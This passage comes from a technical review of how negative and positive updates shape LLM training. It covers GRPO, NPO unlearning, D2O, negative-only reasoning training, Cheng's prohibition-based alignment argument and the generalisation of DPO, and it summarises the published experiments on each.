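η · ( A(y) − C · π(y|x) ),

where A(y) is the answer's weight (zero if it was not in the group) and C is the sum of all the weights. Take an unsampled answer with a probability of 0.05, and set η to 1. The positive half alone has C = 3.46 and lowers this answer's logit by 0.17. The negative half raises it by the same amount, so under GRPO the logit does not change. If we halve the weights on the right answers, C becomes −1.73 and the logit rises by 0.09. In this model, negative updates keep unsampled answers in play, and giving them extra weight actively promotes those answers, good or bad.

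This explains a conflict over unsampled answers within a single group. But averaged over many groups, the two halves should push the model in the same direction, at least if it samples from its full distribution and a grader marks every answer right or wrong. The gradient of log π(y|x) averages to zero over the model's own answers, so lowering the wrong answers moves the model in the same average direction as raising the right ones. If 30% of the answers are right, and the weights are 0.7 for a right answer and −0.3 for a wrong one, the positive half contributes 0.21 times the average gradient of the right answers, and the negative half adds another 0.09 times that gradient.

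So the steady opposition in PPO and GRPO needs a further explanation, and one possible cause is how the models sampled. In the PPO runs, Pythia and Qwen3 drew only from the tokens in the top 90% of the probability, and Qwen3 also used a lower temperature, which favours likely tokens further. Raising the probability of answers sampled this way makes the model more confident in its likely tokens, whether or not the answers are good, and lowering it does the reverse. Since the endpoints consist of the final model's most likely tokens, the positive half would score well and the negative half badly. Negative updates would still preserve variety, but partly by undoing a side effect of the sampling. This argument applies only approximately to PPO, because its scores are not simply right or wrong.

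Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence for the exploration reading in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Math with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and multiplied the weights on either right or wrong answers by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 while leaving the others unchanged. More weight on right answers made the training reward rise faster, but the model's entropy fell and its answers became shorter. More weight on wrong answers kept the entropy higher and the answers longer, but the reward rose more slowly. The ratio between the two weights mattered more than their absolute size. Doubling the weight on right answers had about the same effect as halving the weight on wrong ones. The model did best on validation problems when wrong answers had twice the weight of right ones.

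Exploration also depended on which tokens the negative updates targeted. Entropy rose when Tang and colleagues strengthened the penalty on the most probable fifth of the tokens in wrong answers, and fell when they strengthened it on the least probable fifth. The squeezing effect predicts both results. Negative updates can therefore reduce exploration when they target tokens that already have low probability.

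The halves can also be compared by how much each contributes to the current update. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) splits the GRPO gradient into positive and negative parts and finds that they are similar in size, but the negative part is closer in direction to the whole update (28.0° away, compared with 40.5° for the positive part). It concludes that reinforcement learning often works more by correcting errors than by reinforcing good answers.

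This does not contradict endpoint probing, because one half of the update can largely determine the current step and still push away from the eventual answers. The angles are also hard to interpret, because two vectors of equal length always make the same angle with their sum. The difference between the angles must therefore come either from a remaining difference in length or from the method, which compares the main directions of each layer's gradient matrix instead of the full gradients.

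### Correct steps inside wrong answers

Deng and colleagues measured how a single GRPO update changed the likelihood of right answers a model had just written, whereas endpoint probing uses the answers of a finished model. The model wrote eight answers to each mathematics question, and they kept only the questions with both right and wrong answers. They took one GRPO step on each of these questions, recorded the average change in the log-probability of its right answers, and reset the model before the next question. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

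On many questions, the right answers gained very little probability, and on some they lost it, especially with the DeepSeek model. Deng and colleagues call this *lazy likelihood displacement*. When they removed the negative half of the update, the right answers usually gained much more, on some questions several times as much. But for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the negative half sometimes helped, since the right answers to some questions gained less without it.

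The wrong answers to the worst-affected questions were often nearly right, and one had the correct result in the wrong format. GRPO penalizes every token of a wrong answer equally, even in correct steps, which also makes similar steps in right answers less likely. Deng and colleagues extend Razin and colleagues' analysis of hidden embeddings to groups of answers, and prove that wrong answers do more harm when the model represents them similarly to right ones.

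They used this result to rank questions by how little their right answers should gain. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, six of the top ten questions in this ranking were among the ten with the smallest measured gains, compared with about two for a random ranking. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) finds the same dependence on similarity for models that use search tools. It also finds that wrong answers do more harm when the model assigns them low probability.

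Although the negative half held back the right answers, removing it for a whole training run did not produce a better model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 19.1% on five mathematics benchmarks before training, 39.8% after training with positive updates only, and 41.1% after ordinary GRPO. Positive updates alone produced 94% of GRPO's gain, and about half of the remaining 1.3 points comes from a single problem on AIME 2024. But Tang and colleagues found that training only on right answers made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B worse, so the loss from removing the negative half is not small for every model.

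Deng and colleagues then tried to keep the useful part of the negative half. Their method, NTHR, scores each token of a wrong answer by how much its penalty is expected to harm the right answers in the same group, and reduces the penalty on tokens with high scores. These are often correct steps or terms, such as "prime" and "odd" in a question about odd prime numbers. In the single-update test, NTHR consistently raised the gains of the right answers, and did so more than reducing the penalty on the same number of random tokens.

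After full training runs, NTHR's average benchmark score was higher than GRPO's in all five comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Much of the gain comes from small benchmarks, which weakens the evidence that NTHR improves mathematics. The largest gain was with Qwen2.5-3B, where the score on the AMC problems rose from 35.0% to 47.5%, which accounts for the entire improvement in the average. On MATH500, the largest benchmark for which individual differences are easy to judge, NTHR scored higher than GRPO in three comparisons and lower in two.

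## Training on negative examples alone

If preference training works mainly by teaching a model what to avoid, it should still work without positive examples. Researchers have tried this to make models forget part of their training data, to make them less harmful and to improve their reasoning. Negative-only training can work well, but most successful versions add something to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. Its success also depends heavily on how often the model already gives good answers.

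### Gradient ascent and NPO

The simplest method takes the SFT loss on bad answers and reverses its sign, so that training minimises the average of

log π(y|x).

This raises the SFT loss instead of lowering it, so researchers call it *gradient ascent*. The loss has no maximum, because a log-probability can fall without limit. The updates also don't shrink as training succeeds, because gradient ascent lacks the weight that shrinks in DPO as the margin grows. Training therefore keeps changing parameters that the model needs for other tasks.

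*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the result *catastrophic collapse*. The paper studies *unlearning*, the attempt to remove the influence of particular training examples without retraining the model from scratch. Its main benchmark, TOFU, contains profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. A Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters first learns all the profiles, then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Ideally, it then behaves like a model that learned only the other profiles.

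Gradient ascent briefly brought the model closer to this ideal, but then the model's general ability dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. When the task was to forget 1% of the profiles, forgetting was best after only six training steps. A developer could stop training early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would predict when to stop.

Their alternative, *negative preference optimization* (NPO), is the DPO loss without the chosen answer:

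L = (2/β) · log( 1 + ( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )^β ),

averaged over the answers to forget. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of log π(y|x), as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

W = 2 / ( 1 + ( π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x) )^β ).

The NPO weight is twice the DPO weight for a pair whose chosen answer hasn't changed in probability. It starts at 1 and shrinks as the rejected answer becomes less probable, slowly if β is small. As β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

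NPO greatly slows the divergence that gradient ascent causes, but doesn't stop it. Suppose a step at full weight lowers the answer's log-probability by 1. After 100 steps, gradient ascent has lowered it by 100 and NPO with β at 0.1 by about 29. After 10,000 steps, the drops are 10,000 and about 76. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression. The parameters drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

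On TOFU, forgetting counts as successful if a statistical test finds no significant difference, at the 5% level, between the outputs of the trained model and those of a model that never saw the profiles to be forgotten. When 5% of the profiles had to be forgotten, only NPO and its variants passed. At 10%, the only method that passed while keeping most of the model's general ability was NPO combined with ordinary SFT on the remaining profiles.

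This combination includes a positive update, so it is no longer negative-only training, but the update doesn't supply better answers to the questions being forgotten. Surprisingly, the SFT term also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The model then writes fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors, as a model never trained on them would. The researchers gave the SFT term five times the weight of the NPO term to forget half of the profiles, and twelve times the weight to forget 90%.

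Wang and colleagues applied endpoint probing to NPO on the 5% task, using Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. At every checkpoint in the 70-step run, the negative update pushed the model towards its final answers. They interpret this as a stable implicit target. The loss doesn't specify this target, so it must come from what the model had already learned and from how its parameters link one answer to another. A steady direction is not very surprising when the negative update is the only one acting on the model, and the scores don't measure whether the final answers are good. The result doesn't carry over to DPO, where the negative half did not drive the model towards its final answers on familiar prompts.

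### What holds the rest of the model in place

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, derive a negative-only objective that includes its own stabiliser. Start from imitation of good answers only. Let good(y) be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, let bad(y) be 1 − good(y), and take all averages over answers from the reference model. Then

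average of good(y) · log π(y|x) = average of log π(y|x) − average of bad(y) · log π(y|x).

The first term on the right equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant. In this setting, training a model to imitate the good answers is therefore the same objective as training it to avoid the bad ones while staying close to the reference model.

The KL term is essential to this equivalence. If we give it a weight β, the objective becomes

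maximise −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π) − average of bad(y) · log π(y|x).

If the policy can represent any distribution, the best solution multiplies the reference probability of each good answer by β and of each bad answer by β − 1, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose 20% of the reference model's answers are good. With β at 1, every answer becomes good. With β at 2, the share of good answers rises to 33%, since their odds double from 1:4 to 1:2. With β below 1, the objective has no maximum because pushing the bad answers' probability towards zero improves it without limit, as in gradient ascent.

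The experiments broadly support this. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained the language model Gemma 2B on about 500,000 chat prompts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model marked the best two as good and the other two as bad. Training on the bad answers alone raised the reward when β was above 1 but was unstable when β was too small. Training on the good answers alone was stable at any β. Training on both was faster than training on either alone. Simulated robots that learned to walk and run showed the same dependence on β.

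Another of their experiments shows that negative examples can be valuable when good ones are scarce. They trained a robot arm to stack objects from recordings of 140,000 attempts, of which the first 40,000 had labels for good and bad actions. Imitating all the recordings earned an average reward of 24, and imitating only the labelled good actions earned 27. Imitating everything while pushing down the labelled bad actions earned 77, and adding the good labels raised the reward to 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues built the dataset to make this effect strong. Imitating all the recordings was also a large positive component of the training that earned 77, so the experiment measured how much negative labels add to imitation and did not test them alone.

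*Distributional dispreference optimization* (D2O), from Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, uses the model's own answers as the stabiliser. Duan and colleagues wanted to make models less harmful without relying on the chosen answers in existing safety datasets, because many of these are barely less harmful than the rejected ones, and some are toxic. They keep only the human-labelled bad answers and have the model write K other answers to each prompt. The loss for one prompt is

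L = −log σ( β · (average of the K answers' changes in log-probability) − α · (change for the bad answer) ),

where each change is relative to a reference model. The human labels are all negative, but the loss has a positive half, made up of answers that nobody has judged to be good.

This positive half has much the same effect as the KL term. If the K answers come from an earlier version of the model, raising their average log-probability reduces the KL divergence from that version. D2O thus makes the bad answers less likely while pulling the model back towards what it would already have written. But its positive half may also teach the model something new, because some of the prompts that produced the K answers included moral instructions. Duan and colleagues report that D2O made answers less harmful than the best earlier methods did, with comparable quality.

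They also consider dropping the positive half, which leaves a loss of the same form as NPO. They reject it because it risks making the model forget too much, whereas Zhang and colleagues recommend NPO as a remedy for that same problem. The two positions are compatible because NPO is much more stable than gradient ascent but does nothing to reverse the forgetting. Unlearning is also meant to remove some knowledge.

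### How far suppression can take a model

A KL term can keep a model stable, but it cannot supply good answers that the model hardly ever writes. Suppose a model makes eight kinds of error, all equally likely, and training removes seven of them completely. Suppose also that everything left gains probability in proportion to what it had, so that we only need to rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one:

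| | Good answers before | Each kind of error before | Good answers after | Remaining errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly able model | 20% | 10% | 67% | 33% |
| Model that almost never succeeds | 0.1% | 12.5% | 0.8% | 99.2% |

The odds of a good answer rise eightfold in both cases. The first model goes from usually failing to usually succeeding, while a user of the second would hardly notice the change. To bring the second model to 67% as well, training would have to remove 99.95% of the probability it assigns to bad answers.

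Real training may not rescale probabilities so evenly. The squeezing effect shifts probability towards whatever answer was already most likely, which helps if that answer is good and hurts if it is the eighth error. A network can also learn to avoid the eighth kind of error from examples of the other seven. But without such generalisation, suppression can only select among answers the model already gives with some frequency.

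### Penalising wrong reasoning

The best-known result for negative-only training comes from Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 mathematics problems. Each model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers against the correct ones. Negative-only training used only the wrong solutions, lowering their probability, while positive-only training used only the right ones.

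They report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 measures whether the model can solve a problem at all, given many attempts. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
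| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |

On MATH, negative-only training achieved 93% of PPO's gain in accuracy without directly raising the probability of a correct solution. Positive-only training achieved 81%, and the model became less likely to solve a problem in 256 attempts than before training. But positive-only training had the highest accuracy on the other two benchmarks. These are small tests, and the 53.3% on AIME 2025 means the model solved 16 of 30 problems, compared with 14 before training.

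The untrained model could already solve 96.9% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts, so it resembles the more capable model in the previous example. Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without reasoning at length first, is an even clearer case. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the mode without long reasoning. Negative-only training raised its MATH accuracy to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches in the reasoning mode without further training. GRPO raised it to 93.9%, while positive-only training brought no improvement. The model evidently had the ability already, and penalising its mistakes was enough to bring it out.

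Zhu and colleagues found that negative-only training worked better without a KL penalty, whereas Abdolmaleki and colleagues needed one. The labels may explain the difference. Abdolmaleki's team marked half of the answers as bad however good they were, so training never stopped pushing the model away from answers. In Zhu's experiments, a problem that the model always solved produced no updates. Even so, performance declined over hundreds of steps of negative-only training. Giving the right solutions a tenth of the weight of the wrong ones prevented the decline and raised accuracy on MATH to 76.6%, matching PPO.

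Because the model learns from its own fresh answers, positive-only and negative-only training push it in the same average direction, as in GRPO, apart from details such as clipping. They differ in their noise. On a problem that the model always solves, positive-only training keeps reinforcing whichever solutions the model happens to sample, which can gradually reduce variety, while negative-only training changes nothing. On a problem that the model never solves, positive-only training has no correct answers to reinforce, and negative-only training pushes the model in random directions.

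For a rough estimate, suppose the gradients of individual answers have similar lengths and mostly unrelated directions. The noise then grows with the square root of the number of answers that contribute to an update. Negative-only training has about a third as much noise as positive-only training if the model is right 90% of the time, and about ten times as much if the model is right 1% of the time. We should therefore expect negative-only training to do well on familiar tasks and badly on unfamiliar ones.

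### Later replications

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested this contrast with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model with DAPO, using right and wrong answers together or only one kind. For mathematics they used ordinary problems, and for logic a set of synthetic puzzles called SynLogic, on which the models almost always failed at first. They also tested the logic-trained models on the logic questions in KOR-Bench, a separate benchmark. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

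| Model and test | Before training | Both kinds | Positive-only | Negative-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench logic | 8.0 | 46.4 | 31.2 | 6.8 |

On mathematics, training on wrong answers alone produced nearly the full gain. On the puzzles it produced none, although training on right answers alone produced more than half of the full gain. Wu and colleagues conclude that negative-only training works when the model's abilities already match the task. They classify Llama as a poor match for mathematics, yet negative-only training worked slightly better for it than positive-only training. However, Llama already had considerable ability in mathematics, solving a third of the test problems before training.

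They also found that negative-only training preserved the variety of the model's outputs, as Zhu and colleagues had reported. On the logic puzzles, however, this came with worse results, and variety does not help a model that has found only bad approaches.

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three models and found less benefit from negative-only training than Zhu and colleagues had. Negative-only training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Math's reward, but by less than training on both kinds of answer, and the model's success rate within 32 attempts only matched DAPO's. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got worse, although it did better on validation problems than after positive-only training. Qwen3-8B-Base's reward fluctuated without lasting progress until the model began to produce garbled characters. Tang and colleagues attribute this to training that kept moving probability away from likely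 tokens until irrelevant ones dominated.

Positive-only training failed differently on Qwen3-8B-Base. The model learned to guess results without working them out, and its reward fell sharply, then recovered.

Tang and colleagues also measured how much of each model's output consisted of word sequences that had not appeared earlier in training. Negative-only training produced the highest share of new sequences, and they describe this as discovering new ways to reason. But garbled text is also new, so the measure cannot distinguish discovery from nonsense.

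### Are prohibitions easier to learn than preferences?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) offers a general explanation for why negative signals work. Whether one answer is better than another depends on who is asking and why, and on many qualities that affect one another, such as detail, tone and brevity. No finite set of comparisons can describe all of this, so a model picks up superficial signs of quality, such as agreement with the user. Prohibitions, in contrast, are discrete, and a person or a program can check each one separately. Each new prohibition shrinks the set of permitted answers, and Cheng argues that with enough of them, almost any answer that remains will be acceptable.

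Cheng compares this to Karl Popper's account of science, in which one counterexample can refute a general law but no number of confirmations can prove it. Cheng therefore argues that alignment research should concentrate on learning what people reject. The paper presents no new experiments and relies on published results.

Most of these results do not come from training on negative examples alone. D2O has a positive half made from the model's own answers, and NPO needed an SFT term for its hardest tasks. Cheng also cites KTO, which learns from single answers instead of pairs, but describes it as using answers labelled "desirable" as well as "undesirable" ones. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles, also uses positive examples, although the principles may mostly be prohibitions. The model criticises and revises its own answers, then learns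 to imitate the revised versions. A later stage trains on comparisons between pairs of answers. Of these, only the experiments by Zhu and colleagues used wrong answers alone, and their success depended on the model and the task.

The argument does not show that shrinking the set of answers makes the set good. In the example with eight kinds of error, removing seven of them left the weaker model wrong 99.2% of the time, even though each removal reduced its error rate. Cheng's claim holds if the prohibitions cover nearly everything the model might do wrong. But a short list can cover that much only if its items are very broad, such as "do not contradict established facts", and a model needs a great deal of positive knowledge to obey that single prohibition.

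Prohibitions also depend on context. A hospital's assistant should not reveal a patient's records to a stranger, but it should show them to the patient's doctor. A program that would be malware on someone else's computer can be a legitimate test on one's own. Cheng's example of a clear error, calling Paris the capital of Germany, is easy to check because most people know the answer. Prohibitions can also conflict, for instance when the only way to avoid deceiving someone is to reveal another person's secret.

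The comparison with Popper has a similar weakness. One mistake shows that a solution is not fully correct, but it doesn't make the other steps wrong, and negative-only training usually makes all of them less likely. In a preference pair, the rejected answer may contain no error and simply be the worse of two good answers. If an annotator rejects an answer because it contradicts them, the rejection reflects the same bias towards agreement that Cheng finds in preferences.

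Checkability matters, but it helps in teaching a model what to do as well as what to avoid. The program that Zhu and colleagues used to identify wrong solutions identified right ones just as reliably. Training on the right solutions too, at a low weight, gave better results than ignoring them.

Cheng also predicts that if more capable models differ mainly in what they leave out, their answers should be shorter and denser. The only evidence for this is informal impressions. Tang and colleagues didn't test the prediction directly, but their results suggest the opposite, since answers grew longer under negative-only training and shorter under positive-only training.

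Cheng concedes that prohibitions are not enough to teach helpfulness, creativity or an appropriate tone, and proposes to keep positive preferences for these while using prohibitions to teach safety, accuracy and consistency. This narrower proposal is more plausible, at least for safety rules that someone can state precisely. But the two groups of qualities are hard to train separately. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" breaks almost no prohibition but is useless, so training also needs a positive signal to make the model answer. Zhang and colleagues give the same example of unlearning that achieves forgetting but leaves the model unable to do anything else.

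### Warnings that teach what they warn against

A developer might try to teach a prohibition by describing the bad behaviour in the training text and adding a warning. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested this with insecure computer code. Copies of Llama-3.2-3B trained on different texts mixed with clean code, and then wrote programs for new tasks, such as database queries and logins. The table gives the share of these programs that contained the security flaws:

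| Training text | Programs with flaws |
|---|---|
| No further training | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws without code | 33.3% |
| Mentions in unrelated texts, such as fiction | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warnings hardly helped because this was ordinary next-token training, which raises the probability of every token in the text, including the insecure code after the warning. NPO or DPO would have made a negative update, lowering the probability of the same code. These results are therefore no evidence against negative updates, but they do show that wording alone cannot turn a positive update into a negative one.

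The percentages are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests about 30 programs per condition. That is enough to show that the warned-against code had a large effect, but not that the warnings made no difference. Every program from the model trained on warnings also contained the warning format. The model had learned to write a warning followed by bad code, which is not quite the same as offering the code as good.

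Enkhbayar then tried to correct the behaviour with 15 instructions. Telling the model to write secure code or to act as a security expert had no effect. Telling it that its training might be compromised reduced the flaws to zero. The model could therefore still avoid the insecure code, although the warnings in its training data had not taught it to.

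## Behaviour in situations the training did not cover

Learning what to avoid may change a model's behaviour only where the model would otherwise have done one of those things. Suppose a shop trains its customer-service model on preference pairs whose rejected answers insult customers, promise refunds or reveal wholesale prices. A customer then asks for help forging a receipt. An answer need not contain any of these faults, so a model that has learned only to avoid them will respond much as it would have before preference training.

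However, a network uses the same parameters for many prompts, so training it not to insult people might also make it less sarcastic, and training it not to invent refunds might also make it invent fewer facts. On this view, suppressing a feature changes the model's responses to any prompt that activates it, which may include prompts very different from those in training.

Positive examples don't automatically generalise better than negative ones. A model that has learned to imitate polite replies about late parcels hasn't learned what to do about forged receipts. If a model fails on unfamiliar prompts after preference training, the cause could be the negative updates or narrow training data. To tell which, researchers would need to compare it with a model trained only on positive examples of the same situations, and few experiments include this comparison.

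It also matters whether "negative" describes an answer's content or the training update. "I can't help with that" expresses avoidance, but training on it with SFT raises its probability, so it is a positive target. A DPO pair that rejects a needless refusal makes a negative update, but that update encourages the model to answer. If a model has learned refusals by imitation and then complies with a reworded request, the failure cannot be due to a missing positive target.

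### How a preference reaches a new prompt

Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, derive conditions under which DPO carries over to new prompts. In their simplest model, every answer is one token, the hidden embedding g(x) of each prompt stays fixed, and training changes only the unembeddings. A training pair on prompt x then changes the margin on a new prompt x′ in proportion to

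σ(−βm) · s · ⟨g(x), g(x′)⟩.

Here σ(−βm) is the pair's usual weight, and the inner product measures how similarly the model represents the two prompts. The number s compares their answers and is 2 if both prompts have the same chosen token and the same rejected token, −2 if the tokens have swapped roles, and 0 if the prompts share no answer token.

Im and Li apply this to Anthropic's persona dataset, whose prompts ask whether the model would say a given statement. For a risk-averse persona, the chosen answer is "Yes" for cautious statements and "No" for risky ones. Suppose the embeddings of all statements share a component with squared length 3. Each cautious statement's embedding also has a component c of length 1 at right angles to the shared one, and each risky statement's has −c instead. Leaving out the weight, a cautious training statement changes the margin of "Yes" over "No" on a new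 cautious statement by 2 × (3 + 1) = 8, and a risky one changes it by −2 × (3 − 1) = −4. These add up to 4, so the model learns to say "Yes" to cautious statements it has never seen.

If a statement about politics instead has a vector at right angles to c, the two changes are 2 × 3 = 6 and −2 × 3 = −6, which cancel. Training therefore does not change the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" on this statement, as expected if the worry is correct.

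If the data contain only the risky statements, no other examples cancel their effect. Each one shifts the margin towards "No" by 8 on new risky statements, by 6 on political ones and by 4 on cautious ones, so the model learns to say "No" to almost everything. One-sided data can therefore make avoidance generalise too broadly rather than too narrowly.

SFT on the chosen answers has the same limits in this model. It changes the logits at a new prompt in proportion to the same inner product, and its effects on the political statement again cancel if the model starts undecided between "Yes" and "No". The lack of guidance here is due to the narrow data, not the negative half of the update.

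For data with K concepts, such as personas, and Q training examples on each side of every concept, Im and Li bound the share of new prompts on which the margin has the wrong sign. Under certain conditions on the embeddings, this share is very likely to be at most

2 · K · Q² · exp(−Q^(1/4)/6).

With a single concept, the bound drops below 1 only when Q exceeds five billion, while the persona dataset has 500 statements on each side. Im and Li also derive a tighter bound, but the practical lesson is mostly qualitative. More examples of each concept help, and more concepts make the task harder. The guarantee covers only new prompts from the training distribution, and Im and Li caution that a model's behaviour may not be meaningful on prompts that the training data represent poorly.

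Im and Li also trained all the parameters of Llama-2-7B with DPO on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas. The margin on unseen statements grew more slowly with more personas. The embeddings of different personas had a large part in common, as in the example, and were almost at right angles to one another once they subtracted it. By their formula, learning one persona should therefore teach this model little about another. The possible answers were always "Yes" and "No", so only the prompts in these tests were new.

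### When the answers are new too

Tests with new answers usually examine DPO's implicit reward, β · log(π/π_ref), which ranks a pair correctly if it is higher for the chosen answer. The natural comparison is an *explicit reward model*, which computes a score from the hidden embedding at the end of the answer. Researchers can train both from the same language model with the same pairs and the same loss. Both learn from rejected answers, so the use of negative signals cannot explain any difference in how well they generalise.

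Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on one of three preference datasets and tested them on five others, using models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons between them. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. They report that the implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most. The explicit model also did better when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the model writing the answers changed.

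The difference affected a trained model's answers. DPO on UltraFeedback raised Gemma-2B's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval from 5.9% to 10.1%. Lin and colleagues then ran two more rounds of DPO on pairs made from the model's own answers to new prompts. The win rate rose to 13.9% when they used the explicit reward model to pick the better answers, but only to 11.1% when they used the implicit reward.

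*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise concludes that DPO's simplicity comes at the cost of generalisation. But the type of shift matters, as Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, by the lead author of the work on likelihood displacement. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback or on RewardMATH, a set of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. These are the average accuracies, where guessing would score 50%:

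| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

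After training on chat, the implicit reward did better than the explicit one on mathematics and code, so DPO does not always generalise worse to distant subjects. The implicit reward's clearest weakness was in handling new wording. After training on mathematics, it was almost perfect on held-out pairs but no better than guessing on another mathematics benchmark.

Razin and colleagues showed this weakness more clearly in a smaller experiment. They wrote four answers that agree with a statement as the chosen answers and four that disagree as the rejected ones. After training, both kinds of reward ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, so it almost always preferred the answer that disagreed.

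The side effects of softmax explain the reversal. Raising the probability of "Yes" can lower that of "Sure", and lowering the probability of "No" can raise that of "Never". The explicit model avoids this because it scores an answer by its embedding, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

When answers are single tokens and hidden embeddings are fixed, the two side effects cancel, as described in the section on where the removed probability goes. Razin and colleagues use this to prove that training doesn't change the difference in reward between two answer tokens that never appear in the training pairs, so the implicit reward's accuracy on them stays at 50%. This theorem doesn't contradict Im and Li's guarantee, because Im and Li assume that the answers to new prompts are familiar.

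Training against one wording of a bad answer can make another wording of it more likely. The part of the update that raises the preferred answer has a similar problem, because raising the probability of one good wording can lower that of another. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises probabilities through the same softmax, so this applies to it too. Razin and colleagues compared two kinds of reward and did not isolate the effect of the rejected answers, so the reversal is not evidence that training only on good answers would have generalised better.

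### Recognising good answers without producing them

A model can rank answers correctly and still be unable to write a good one. Razin and colleagues show this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs in which the chosen answer was a valid route and the rejected one was not. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit reward, but the model produced no valid routes, even for the networks it had trained on.

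They also prove that this can happen in general. A model can learn to rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a reward gap of δ without increasing the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). If δ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the factor is about 7.4. A model that finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts before training could then learn to rank every pair correctly and still succeed only about seven times in a billion.

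This experiment is the clearest case of a model learning to tell good answers from bad without learning to produce good ones. The difficulty of the task probably explains much of the failure, and a small model trained only to imitate valid routes might also have been unable to find new ones. Most of these studies measure how accurately a model picks the better answer in new pairs, but the experiment shows that this accuracy is weak evidence about what the model will write.

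A larger preference margin can also accompany worse reasoning. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at many values of β and tested them on logic questions. For LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between preference margin and performance was −0.91, so the runs that separated the training preferences most clearly tended to score worst. Mistral-7B did well on the logic questions only in a narrow band around β = 0.01. Some of the damage from training at a high β also remained after Pollanen lowered β again. The experiment did not vary the balance between positive and negative updates, so it cannot show which of them caused the damage.

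### Whether DPO removes bad behaviour or steers around it

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how toxic language is produced inside GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each. Each neuron has a *key vector*, which determines how strongly the current text activates it, and a *value vector*, which it adds to the hidden embedding in proportion to its activation. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the hidden embeddings, then picked out the value vectors closest to the direction the classifier associated with toxicity. Many of these made swear words and insults more likely.

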